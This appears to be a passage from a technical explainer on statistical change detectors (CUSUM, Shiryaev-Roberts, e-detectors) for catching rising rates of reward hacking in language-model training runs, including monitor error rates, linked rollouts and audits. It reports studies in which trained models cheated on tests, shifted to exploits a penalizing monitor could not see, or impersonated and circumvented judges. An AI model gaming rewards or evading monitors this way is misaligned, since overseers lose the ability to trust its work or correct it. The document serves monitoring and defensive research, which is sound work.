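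A test of one fixed hypothesis pools all the data. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 clean rollouts and then find 4 hits in the next 60. The whole record fits a constant rate of 0.1% slightly better than one of 1%, but the last 60 rollouts alone favor 1% by about 6,000 to 1.

Choosing the last 60 rollouts after seeing the hits is a form of peeking, so a change detector needs a stricter threshold than a single test. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe change detection as a repeated likelihood ratio test, because it has to cover every possible change time. These tests share most of their data, which makes the error rates harder to calculate.

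Researchers have begun to apply these methods to trained language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change detectors for deployed models and notes that an alarm may also invalidate guarantees established before the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for a change within a single answer, at the token where a false statement begins. In a training run, the policy itself changes, and reviewers see the change only through separate rollouts.

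### Average run length and detection delay

The *average run length* is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A higher threshold makes both longer, so developers usually choose an acceptable average run length and then look for the detector with the shortest delay.

Reviewers who read 60 rollouts every 50 steps read 720 in a 600-step training run. An average run length of 10,000 rollouts therefore spans about 14 healthy training runs.

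A bound on the average run length is a weaker guarantee than an e-process's 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A detector with a finite average run length will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. In return, its detection delay doesn't have to grow with the length of the healthy period.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a score S, which starts at 0, and reviewers update it after each rollout:

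1. Add the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the result's probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the baseline.
2. If the score is now below 0, set it to 0.
3. If the score has reached the threshold h, raise an alarm.

For a baseline of 0.1% and a new rate of 1%, the statistic rises by 2.303 for a hit and falls by 0.00905 for a clean rollout, as in Wald's test. Setting the threshold h to the natural logarithm of the desired average run length is always safe. For an average run length of 10,000 rollouts, h is 9.21.

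In this made-up sequence, one stray hit comes early and a cluster follows later.

| Rollouts | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | clean | 0 |
| 100 | hit | 2.30 |
| 101–419 | clean | 0 |
| 420 | hit | 2.30 |
| 421–449 | clean | 2.04 |
| 450 | hit | 4.34 |
| 451–499 | clean | 3.90 |
| 500 | hit | 6.20 |
| 501–529 | clean | 5.94 |
| 530 | hit | 8.24 |
| 531–609 | clean | 7.53 |
| 610 | hit | 9.83 (alarm) |

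The score stays at 0 through the first 99 clean rollouts, so later hits raise it from 0 rather than from a negative value. The stray hit at rollout 100 raises the score, which returns to 0 by rollout 355. This CUSUM raises an alarm after four hits in a row. Otherwise, it needs at least five hits, with no more than about 254 clean rollouts among them.

The reset works because the score always equals the evidence for the most favorable starting time. A score of 0 means the data give no reason to think the rate has risen yet. Rollout 419, where the score was last 0 before the alarm, is a rough estimate of when the rise began.

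Surgery was the first major field application of the CUSUM version for yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026). Researchers used it to track whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable baseline. As with rollouts, each observation was a single outcome and bad outcomes were rare.

### The Shiryaev-Roberts sum

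CUSUM keeps only the best starting time. The *Shiryaev-Roberts* procedure adds up the evidence for all of them. Its total R starts at 0, and each rollout changes it to

R = (previous R + 1) × likelihood ratio

The 1 represents a new possible starting time. The likelihood ratio is again 10 for a hit and 0.991 for a clean rollout. An alarm at R = 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 rollouts before a false alarm.

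In the sequence above, R is 65 just before the first hit and 661 just after it. It falls to 141 by rollout 419, and the next hit raises it to 1,417. The hit at rollout 450 raises it to about 11,200 and triggers the Shiryaev-Roberts alarm, 160 rollouts before the CUSUM alarm.

The comparison is unfair to CUSUM because h = 9.21 is far stricter than necessary. If the healthy rate is exactly 0.1%, CUSUM's true average run length at this threshold is about 3.2 million rollouts, while that of Shiryaev-Roberts with a threshold of 10,000 is between 10,000 and 100,000. Lowering h to about 3.6 reduces CUSUM's true average run length to 10,000, and it would then raise its alarm at rollout 450 too.

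Each procedure is optimal in its own sense when the observations are independent, both rates are known and the change is abrupt. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its average delay under the worst combination of change time and earlier observations. He proved CUSUM nearly optimal by this standard when the average time to a false alarm is long, and George Moustakides later proved it exactly optimal. CUSUM's average delay is longest when the earlier observations leave its score at 0.

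Shiryaev-Roberts is exactly optimal for the detection delay summed over all possible times of change. It is also very close to optimal by Moshe Pollak's standard, which measures the delay at the worst time of change, averaged over the histories that didn't trigger an alarm before it. The threshold reviewers set and the new rate they tune for matter more than which of the two procedures they use.

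### How long detection takes

The average delay depends on how much evidence each rollout provides after the change. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when the new distribution is the true one. For a new rate q and a baseline p, it is

D(q‖p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With q = 1% and p = 0.1%, hits contribute 0.0230 and clean rollouts −0.0090, so D is about 0.0141. For long run lengths,

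average delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D(q‖p)

Wang and Xie explain that when the average run length is very large, no detector with the same average run length can do much better than a CUSUM tuned to the right rate. A CUSUM tuned to the wrong rate gathers evidence more slowly.

| New rate | D per rollout | Delay if tuned to the new rate | Delay if tuned to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0041 | 2,270 | 3,670 |
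| 1% | 0.0141 | 655 | 655 |
| 2% | 0.0411 | 224 | 248 |
| 5% | 0.148 | 62 | 86 |
| 10% | 0.367 | 25 | 41 |

These figures are for a baseline of 0.1% and a run length of 10,000, with h = 9.21. At a new rate of 10%, real delays are slightly longer because the score rises by a fixed step with each hit. They average about 31 rollouts for the CUSUM tuned to 10%, and 50 for the one tuned to 1%, which needs a fifth hit to reach h.

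The rule also leaves out a constant, which is large when hits are rare. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give a more precise version that subtracts this constant from the logarithm. With h = 3.6, which gives a true average run length of 10,000, CUSUM detects a jump to 1% after about 240 rollouts instead of 655.

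That saving depends on knowing the healthy rate. If the rate is really 0.2%, the average run length at h = 3.6 drops from 10,000 to about 2,800. At h = 9.21 it is still about 83,000. Reviewers who are confident in their baseline can therefore lower the threshold considerably, but the higher threshold keeps false alarms rare even if the baseline is somewhat wrong.

### A rate that keeps climbing

At 60 rollouts every 50 training steps, reading 655 rollouts takes about 546 steps. If the rate jumped to 1% and stayed there, the exploit would go unnoticed for most of a 600-step run.

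In the running example, the rate passes 1% at step 300 and keeps climbing, so evidence accumulates faster with every check. A CUSUM tuned to 1% with h = 9.21 typically raises its alarm around step 425, when the rate is 6.4%. This is about 125 steps, or 150 reviewed rollouts, after the rate passed 1%.

Liang and colleagues worked out the general rule for rates that continue to change. The alarm comes roughly when the divergence, summed over the observations since the change, reaches the logarithm of the average run length. In the running example, the checks at steps 250, 300, 350 and 400 add about 0.2, 0.8, 2.7 and 7.5. The total passes that logarithm, 9.21, during the check at step 400, which supplies two-thirds of the evidence.

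Reaching that ideal requires knowing the growth curve. For every possible starting time, the detector has to compare the data with the rates expected under the curve. The best starting time can move backwards as new data arrive, so a simple running score isn't enough. Liang and colleagues consider only starting times within a recent window, which keeps the calculation manageable.

Deng and colleagues found that the curve depends on the training recipe, so developers will seldom know it. Knowing it adds little here, however. An ordinary CUSUM tuned to 1% accumulates about 8.9 on average by the end of the check at step 400. It has roughly an even chance of having raised its alarm by then, and a 97% chance by step 450.

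The number of rollouts per check largely determines how common the exploit is when the alarm goes off. The following figures assume continuous reading and no chance variation.

| Rollouts per 50 steps | Typical alarm | Rate at the alarm | Rollouts read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | step 510 | 20% | 153 |
| 30 | step 466 | 11% | 280 |
| 60 | step 425 | 6.4% | 510 |
| 120 | step 389 | 3.8% | 934 |
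| 300 | step 348 | 2.0% | 2,088 |

Each doubling in this table gains 36 to 44 steps. An increase from 60 to 300 cuts the rate at the alarm by about two-thirds.

Reducing false alarms adds much less delay when the rate is growing than when it is steady. For a steady 1% rate, raising the average run length from 10,000 to a million increases the delay from 655 rollouts to 982, which is another 273 steps. In the running example, the same change delays the alarm by only about 23 steps, because the exploit becomes common enough to provide the extra evidence quickly. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for a measurement whose average grows exponentially, where the delay increases very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the run length.

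An abrupt jump to a high rate is easy to detect. If the rate went straight to 10%, one check of 60 rollouts would usually be enough, and most of the delay would come from waiting for the next check.

A rise that fades is harder to detect. Liang and colleagues show that detection performs very poorly when the evidence per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the change. The total evidence then grows only logarithmically with n. An exploit that appears and fades within a few checks may never bring the score to the threshold, even if the policy produced thousands of examples.

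### E-detectors

The procedures described so far compare two exact rates. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, extend them to cases where the healthy distribution is known only loosely. Their method starts a new e-process at every observation. Summing the e-processes gives a Shiryaev-Roberts detector, and taking the largest gives a CUSUM detector.

The betting example shows why the sum limits false alarms. A new bettor arrives with 1 unit before every rollout and bets all their money on each rollout from then on, so after n rollouts the bettors have brought in n units. If the rate has never exceeded 0.1%, no bet was favorable, so their average total wealth when reviewers stop is at most the average number of rollouts read. An alarm requires total wealth of at least A, so the average number of rollouts before a false alarm is at least A.

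As with a single e-process, the healthy rate can drift from checkpoint to checkpoint, as long as it never exceeds 0.1%.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They wanted to detect when the team's average points difference had risen from −1 or lower to above +1. They assumed no particular distribution of scores, only that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

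The largest e-process never exceeds the sum, so at the same threshold the CUSUM version never raises an alarm before the sum does. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless the healthy distribution is known well enough to justify a lower CUSUM threshold.

An average run length does not determine how many false alarms come early. By the same betting argument, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A. In a run with 720 reviewed rollouts, this limit is 7.2% for A = 10,000 and 5% for A = 14,400.

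Developers who don't know how long a run will last can start later bettors with less money, so that the starting amounts add up to at most 1 unit. The bettors' total money is then an ordinary e-process, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/A. However, later changes take longer to detect, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time of change.

#### Mixtures for an unknown new rate

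The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, as with e-processes. Reviewers can therefore run four detectors, tuned to rates of 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and raise an alarm when the average of the four reaches 10,000.

The average of the four detectors' totals is always at least a quarter of the best detector's total, so using the average lowers the log evidence by at most ln 4, or 1.39. By the delay rule, this raises the delay at a new rate of 10% from 25 rollouts to 29, well below the 41 rollouts that a detector tuned to 1% needs. At a new rate of 1%, the delay rises from 655 rollouts to about 753.

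Picking whichever detector looks best at each moment would be faster, but it would break the guarantee. Shin and colleagues also describe a version that adds detectors as data accumulate, for cases where even the plausible range of new rates is unknown.

### When nobody knows the baseline

Shin and colleagues' method requires setting a limit on the healthy rate in advance. The baseline of 0.1% was an assumption, and some models exceed it before training starts.

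*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removed this requirement. Its detector calculates a Shiryaev-Roberts total against every candidate constant rate and raises an alarm only when the smallest total reaches A, which means that no constant rate fits the data well. The average run length is still at least A, and the m/A limit still holds.

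The detector has to learn the old rate from the data, so it works best when the change comes late. In one experiment, Saha and Ramdas changed the rate of a yes-or-no outcome from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, with A = 100,000. A simplified version of the detector had a median delay of 314 observations, compared with 132 from the delay rule for known rates.

Early changes can be impossible to detect. For detectors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, Saha and Ramdas proved that a change after T observations gets detected with probability at most

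(T × D(p‖q) + ln 2) / ln(1/α)

The divergence here runs in the opposite direction, from the new rate to the old one, and is about 0.0067 for a rise from 0.1% to 1%. If the rise comes after 100 reviewed rollouts and α is 5%, the chance of detecting it is at most 46%, no matter how many rollouts reviewers read afterwards. A policy with a constant rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no instances of the behavior in its first 100 rollouts, so reviewers can't rule out from the early data that the rate was 1% all along.

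#### Baselines that absorb a slow rise

A simpler approach, estimating the baseline from early checkpoints and treating it as known, delays detection if the exploit is already growing. In the running example, reviewers who use all six checks up to step 300 would expect about 1.1 hits in 360 rollouts, which gives a baseline of 0.31%. The evidence per rollout at a new rate of 1% then drops by about two-thirds, and the delay roughly triples.

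A baseline that moves with the data can absorb a slow rise completely. Public health agencies use moving baselines to look for outbreaks. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes two versions from the Early Aberration Reporting System. C1 compares the latest count with the average of the seven before it, and C2 skips the two most recent counts and averages the seven before those. Both raise an alarm when the latest count is more than three standard deviations above the average. (Despite the C, which stands for CUSUM, both of these only compare the current count with a recent average.)

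If an exploit's rate doubles every ten checks, it could climb from 0.1% to more than 10% in 70 checks, yet at each check it would be only about 31% above the average of the previous seven. Skipping the two checks just before the current one, as C2 does, raises the difference to about 50%. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls this skipped period a guard band. The difference is still far too small to detect with a few dozen rollouts per check.

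Borrowing a baseline from other healthy runs also has a problem. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested alarms on training runs of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The researchers split each run into a healthy branch and branches damaged by duplicated data, a high learning rate or a change in the type of text. The alarms measured the effective number of dimensions in the model's internal representations and took their baseline from other runs.

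The detectors caught every kind of damage within 10 to 60 steps. But they raised false alarms on all three healthy branches tested, even with thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations. Healthy runs differed from one another by more than the noise within any one run. One had a value of 814.2 while the others were near 813, and the noise within a run was only about 0.5.

Measuring each run from the point where it split helped distinguish false alarms, which came at least 140 steps after the split, from alarms for real damage, which came within 60 steps. The researchers made this correction after seeing the results, and three runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The alarms also gave no useful lead over an ordinary measurement of the model's prediction error on a fixed text.

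Developers can avoid much of this problem when they monitor exploits, because they rarely need to know a healthy policy's exact exploit rate. They can decide before the run how much of the behavior they will tolerate, such as 0.1%, and test against that limit throughout, since a slow rise can't move it. If the model starts above any tolerable limit, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did, a large sample from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning is a safer baseline than one that includes later checkpoints.

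### Detecting a fall

Developers who add a penalty or close a loophole want to know whether the rate has fallen. A downward CUSUM swaps the two rates, so clean rollouts raise the score and hits lower it.

A fall to a low rate takes longer to detect than a rise from that rate, because each clean rollout is only weak evidence of a fall. When the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, each clean rollout adds 0.00905 to the score, which reaches 9.21 only after at least 1,018 of them. The average delay is about 1,370 rollouts, twice as long as for a rise from 0.1% to 1%. At 60 rollouts every 50 steps, that is more than 1,100 steps. A fall from 10% to 1% takes only about 129 rollouts to detect.

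A detector for rises will not detect a fall. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, a conventional monitor that tested for change in only one direction missed the damage from duplicated data entirely. Reviewers can run an upward and a downward e-detector against the same baseline and raise an alarm when their average reaches the threshold. Averaging lowers the log evidence by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, compared with running only the detector for the correct direction.

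Reviewers should also keep the detector for rises running after the rate falls, because cheating can return, as it did in *From Rebound to Remedy*. If the detector is a CUSUM, it would be back near 0 after a long enough period with few hits, and that period would not offset the new hits.

### CUSUM on language-model checkpoints

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied a form of CUSUM to training checkpoints of Meta's OPT language model to find when it learned each of 67 grammatical distinctions. The checkpoints came from ordinary training on 100 million words of text rather than from reinforcement learning.

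For each distinction, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. At each checkpoint, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sentence better, and calculated the gap between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The checkpoints ran from step 100 to step 30,800 and were closer together early in training.

In 24 of the 67 categories, the ungrammatical sentences were more predictable to the model both early and late in training. No category went from a correct preference early on to a wrong one later. Because the wrong preferences usually appeared early and persisted, the researchers wanted to find when each one began.

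Unlike Page's CUSUM, theirs subtracts the average gap up to each checkpoint from the average gap after it. The checkpoint with the largest absolute difference is the estimated time of change. The method needs the whole training history, so it can't raise an alarm while a run is in progress. It also has no threshold or average run length, and it returns a checkpoint even if nothing changed.

Manna and colleagues compared the results with those of *ruptures*, a software library that divides a series into segments with different distributions. The two methods often disagreed.

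| Grammatical category | CUSUM | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 20,000 | 6,850 |
| Questions about an object | 350 | 9,750 |
| Island constraint on adjuncts | 2,300 | 4,900 |

Across the nine categories where the model began with the wrong preference and later corrected it, the average detected change point was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures.

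Part of the disagreement probably comes from the formula. Near either end of the run, one of the two averages covers only a few checkpoints, so it is noisy and large differences are more likely. Many of the CUSUM estimates are close to an end, at step 350 or after step 28,000. The standard version corrects for this by giving less weight to splits near the ends. The uneven spacing of checkpoints adds to the problem, because averaging over them gives early training far more weight than its share of the steps.

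## Flagging errors, linked rollouts and exploits nobody listed

The delay calculations so far assume that the reviewer recognizes every exploit and never mistakes honest work for one. They also assume that rollouts are independent, that the tasks stay the same and that someone has already described the exploit. Training runs violate all of these assumptions. Some of the resulting problems are easy to fix, but others have only partial remedies.

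### Flagging errors

A monitor makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags a rollout that shows the behavior. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the probability that it flags one that doesn't. If the behavior rate is p,

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 80% and f = 1%, a true rise from 0.1% to 1% raises the flagged rate only from 1.08% to 1.79%. The delay rule for change detectors, with an average run length of 10,000, can be used to estimate how much this slows detection.

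| Sensitivity | False positives | Flagged rate before and after | Rollouts to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.1% to 1% | 655 |
| 80% | none | 0.08% to 0.8% | 820 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.18% to 0.90% | 1,260 |
| 100% | 1% | 1.10% to 1.99% | 3,130 |
| 80% | 1% | 1.08% to 1.79% | 4,660 |

False positives increase the number of rollouts needed for detection more than missed exploits do. Missing a fifth of the exploits raises that number by a quarter, while flagging 1% of honest work raises it almost fivefold, even if the monitor misses nothing. With both errors, detection takes about seven times as many rollouts as with a perfect reviewer.

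An automated monitor can often review 4,660 rollouts, which is a little over half of one batch of 8,192. Screening can take very little compute if it uses *probes*, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Developers can then send only the flagged rollouts to a slower and more careful reviewer. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond at the end.

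Suppose a second reviewer confirms 90% of the correctly flagged exploits and 5% of the false positives. If its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, the pair has a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and the number of rollouts falls from 4,660 to about 1,190.

Screening more rollouts reduces chance variation, but it doesn't help if the false positive rate f changes. A policy that learns to write longer programs with more printed output might trigger more false positives without cheating more often. If f drifts from 1% to 1.7%, the flagged rate rises just as it would if the true rate had gone from 0.1% to 1%.

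#### Correcting the flagged rate

Solving the equation above for p gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

A flagged rate of 1.79% gives an estimated true rate of (1.79 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 1%. The formula works well for common behaviors, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate f can cause a large error in the estimate. If the true rate is 0.1% and f is 1.1% rather than the assumed 1%, the formula gives 0.23%, more than double the true rate. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 rollouts known to be honest.

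It is better to have people read some of the flagged rollouts and some of the unflagged ones. The estimate is then

p = flagged rate × share of flagged that are hits + unflagged rate × share of unflagged that are hits

At a true exploit rate of 1%, a batch of 8,192 rollouts contains about 147 flagged rollouts, of which 66 are exploits. The other 16 or so exploits are among the 8,045 unflagged rollouts. Reading a few dozen flagged rollouts is enough to estimate their contribution to the rate easily, but the contribution of the unflagged rollouts is hard to estimate. A sample of 300 unflagged rollouts would contain no exploits 54% of the time, and a single exploit in the sample would add 0.33 percentage points to the estimated rate.

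A change detector doesn't need the second term as long as s stays constant. If people read every flagged rollout and count only confirmed exploits, false positives drop out and the table's figure of 820 rollouts applies. People would need to read only about 15 of those 820, which takes a little over an hour, compared with 55 hours for 655 rollouts chosen at random. In the running example, a sample of 60 rollouts at step 300 would contain about 27 exploits if reviewers drew it from the flagged rollouts, and 0.6 if they drew it from all rollouts.

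### Monitors that lose their grip

A monitor's sensitivity can change during a run. Sometimes developers cause this by updating the monitor's prompt or underlying model. They can handle such an update by running both versions on the same rollouts and restarting the detector with a new baseline.

Training can also change the policy so that the monitor no longer catches its exploits, most directly when developers subtract reward from flagged rollouts. Suppose four-fifths of exploits are visible, meaning the monitor always flags them, and the rest are hidden, meaning it never does. Both kinds earn the same advantage before the penalty, which is twice that advantage. At the running example's speed, hidden exploits then grow tenfold every 150 steps while visible ones shrink tenfold. The monitor still flags 1% of honest work.

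| Steps since the penalty began | Visible exploits | Hidden exploits | Flagged rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.79% | 80% |
| 150 | 0.08% | 2.0% | 1.06% | 4% |
| 300 | 0.007% | 17% | 0.84% | 0.04% |

After 150 steps the true rate has doubled, but the flagged rate is back at its healthy level of about 1.08%, so a detector for falls would report that the penalty had worked. By step 300 the flagged rate is lower than that of a healthy policy, because honest work is rarer and the monitor flags less of it by mistake. The correction formula doesn't help here because it assumes that s is still 80%.

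Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in the Countdown-Code arithmetic game in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B that cheated in 4.7% of rollouts after fine-tuning on examples. The model replaced the test with a trivial one in 2.0% of rollouts, deleted the check that each number appears exactly once in 1.6%, and used other tricks in the rest of the rollouts where it cheated. Their monitor flagged every trivial test and nothing else. With no penalty, the model came to write trivial tests in most rollouts. With a penalty, it stopped writing them altogether but deleted the number check in about 26% of rollouts, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. The size of the penalty made little difference.

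Dropping flagged rollouts from the updates instead of penalizing them led to the same outcome in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for words such as "actually", "exactly" and "indeed". The monitor flagged the first two but not "indeed", and the model trained with a penalty learned to say "indeed" consistently.

Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which penalties would backfire, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice. The monitors in these experiments were simple programs with fixed blind spots. Language-model monitors have failed in other ways. Hu and colleagues cite policies that learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, to impersonate the judge, or to get around it by taking actions of their own.

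Developers can also train against a monitor unintentionally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses cases where this happened with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It warns that accidental pressure on signals meant to be held out of training can make evaluations badly misleading. Developers who compare several versions of a reward and keep the one with the fewest flags apply a weaker form of the same pressure by hand.

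#### Auditing what the monitor passed

The most dependable way to find exploits the monitor misses is to read a random sample of unflagged rollouts at regular intervals, even when the monitor flags very little. In the example above, reviewers who read 60 unflagged rollouts every 50 steps have an 87% chance of finding a hidden exploit by step 150. By step 200, when the true rate is about 4%, the chance is 99%. A change detector can run on these audits as on any other stream of reviewed rollouts.

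The audits have to use fresh rollouts. Rerunning the monitor on an old labeled set shows whether the monitor has changed, but the set contains only the kinds of exploit the policy used at the time.

#### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Ward and colleagues propose a different use for the flags in a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning). They add two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard. Flagged rollouts update only the discard set, and other rollouts update both. A flag doesn't change the reward, so a policy gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. After training, the developers delete the discard set.

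Before the deletion, the Countdown-Code model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of rollouts. Afterwards it cheated in 1.6%, less than at the start, and its success rate on a version of the game with no way to cheat had risen from 60% to 79%. Deleting half of the new neurons in a model trained without routed updates left it cheating in about 22% of rollouts, so the larger drop depended on the routing. Exploits that the monitor couldn't detect never became established during the run, perhaps because the policy was already earning reward from one exploit and had little to gain from another.

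GRAFT keeps the flagged rate more informative during a run but makes the logs harder to interpret. The logs record rollouts from the full policy, which may cheat constantly, so reviewers must test the trimmed model separately to learn the rate users will face. If every rollout becomes an exploit, training has no legitimate solutions to reinforce, and useful skills can end up in the neurons that developers delete. Ward and colleagues often found that penalties led to better performance on the intended task.

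### Linked rollouts

Reviewers learn less from sixteen attempts at the same prompt than from one attempt at each of sixteen prompts. If the shared prompt happens to suggest the exploit, many of the attempts will use it, and if it doesn't, perhaps none will.

To measure the loss, score each rollout 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, so that each score has variance v = p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between two rollouts from the same prompt. The variance of the total for a group of G rollouts is the sum of G variances and G(G − 1) covariances, each equal to r × v:

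G × v + G(G − 1) × r × v = G × v × [1 + (G − 1) × r]

Independent rollouts would give G × v. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of rollouts by it gives the effective sample size. For groups of 16 with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, so 1,600 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 188. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective sample size to about 914.

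A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. It arises if the exploit works on only a few prompts and the policy uses it half the time on those. At an overall rate of 1%, about 2% of prompts would then be exploitable. A sample of 100 prompts would have a 13% chance of including none of them, in which case all 1,600 rollouts would be clean. If the rollouts were independent, the chance of that would be about one in ten million. The correlation is likely to rise as the exploit spreads, because training makes the policy use the exploit more consistently on the prompts where it works.

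Linked rollouts also cause false alarms. If a healthy policy has a rate of 0.1%, again concentrated on prompts where half the attempts are hits, about one prompt in 500 is exploitable. Reading all 16 of that prompt's rollouts will almost always push a CUSUM past its threshold of 9.21. False alarms then come roughly every 8,000 rollouts, compared with every 3.2 million if the rollouts were independent. The threshold was meant to guarantee at least 10,000 rollouts between false alarms.

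Human reviewers can avoid the problem by reading one rollout per prompt. A batch of 8,192 rollouts in groups of 16 has 512 prompts, enough for a check of 60 or 300 rollouts.

An automated monitor that screens whole batches can make one bet per group. In the earlier example, a hit multiplied the bettor's money by 10 and a clean rollout multiplied it by 0.991. For a group of 16 rollouts, the bettor multiplies the money by the average of the 16 factors instead of their product. If the rate is within its limit, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too, however correlated the rollouts are. A group with 8 hits multiplies the money by 5.5, whereas using the product would multiply it by about 93 million.

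### A changing mix of tasks

The overall rate is an average over tasks, so it can change even when the policy doesn't. Suppose the policy cheats on 2% of coding tasks and never on other tasks. If coding tasks make up 5% of each batch, the overall rate is 0.1%. If the developers raise that share to 50%, the overall rate rises to 1%, and a detector will correctly report a change that learning didn't cause.

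A changing mix of tasks can also hide a real rise in cheating. If the cheating rate on coding tasks rises from 2% to 10% while their share of the mix falls from 5% to 1%, the overall rate stays at 0.1%.

The mix can shift without anyone deciding to change it. Some training programs discard groups in which every rollout earns the same score, since these groups produce no update. When an exploit succeeds in all 16 attempts at a prompt, that prompt drops out. Reviewers who sample only the groups used for updates will then undercount the exploit on the prompts where it works best.

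Weighting each environment's current rate by its share at the start of the run fixes this by holding the mix constant. In the first example the reweighted rate stays at 0.1%, and in the second it rises to 0.5%. Reweighting requires stratified sampling so that small environments supply enough rollouts.

Fixed probe prompts correct for tasks getting easier or harder within an environment, which reweighting by environment doesn't do. An environment that developers add during training needs its own detector, because neither method provides a baseline for it. An alarm caused by a new mix of tasks still deserves attention, because the policy is producing more exploits than before and the updates are reinforcing them.

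### Watching many categories

Developers usually worry about more than one exploit. If they run 100 separate detectors, each with a guaranteed average run length of 10,000, a healthy training run with 720 reviewed rollouts could average as many as seven false alarms.

Averaging the 100 detectors and applying a single threshold fixes this, as it did for detectors tuned to different rates. The log evidence needed rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6, which lengthens the delay for a steady rise from 0.1% to 1% by about half, to 982 rollouts. As before, the added delay is much smaller for a growing exploit. The delay increases slowly with the number of categories, and even 10,000 categories would only double the original delay for the steady rise.

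The weights can be unequal. Developers who expect their model to tamper with tests can give that category half the weight and divide the rest among the other 99. A steady rise in test tampering then takes about 704 rollouts to detect, and a rise in any other category about 1,030.

Combining all the categories into a single "any exploit" test usually makes detection slower. Suppose each of 100 categories has a healthy rate of 0.01%, for a total of 1%, and one of them rises by 0.9 percentage points. The total goes from 1% to 1.9%, which takes about 2,850 rollouts to detect. The averaged detectors need about 430, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.91% is easy to detect even with the stricter threshold. The combined test is faster only when many categories rise together. A reviewer can check each rollout for all 100 categories, so keeping them separate doesn't require reading more rollouts.

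### Exploits nobody listed

Adding categories doesn't help if none of them covers the new exploit. Reviewers count it as clean, so each instance shifts the evidence in the wrong direction.

This can happen in careful organizations. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for those behaviors, including a misconfigured security exercise with no solution within the rules. Such tests will catch the same behavior next time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed evaluations as a way to measure known risks, and lists monitoring during training and adversarial auditing as separate methods.

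People can find unlisted exploits by reading rollouts without a checklist and asking whether the model did each task as the task's designers intended. If readers notice an unfamiliar exploit half the time it appears, they need to read about 600 random rollouts for a 95% chance of catching one that occurs in 1% of rollouts.

Counting the rollouts that readers find odd isn't much use, because healthy policies do odd things too. If readers mark 2% of healthy rollouts as odd and the new exploit raises that to 3%, a change detector needs about 4,200 readings to pick up the increase. Describing what was odd is more useful, because reviewers can then search for a specific behavior, such as "deletes the check that each number appears once", whose rate in healthy rollouts may be close to zero.

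If someone invents a category after seeing suspicious rollouts, those rollouts can't count as evidence for it, for the same reason that reviewers can't choose a starting time after seeing the hits. The category's detector has to start with rollouts read after the definition was written. Developers can reserve part of the total weight at the beginning for new categories. A new category that receives 5% of the total weight needs an extra ln 20, or 3.0, in log evidence, which is about 213 more rollouts for a steady rise to 1%. Reviewers can still search the old logs to find out when the behavior began.

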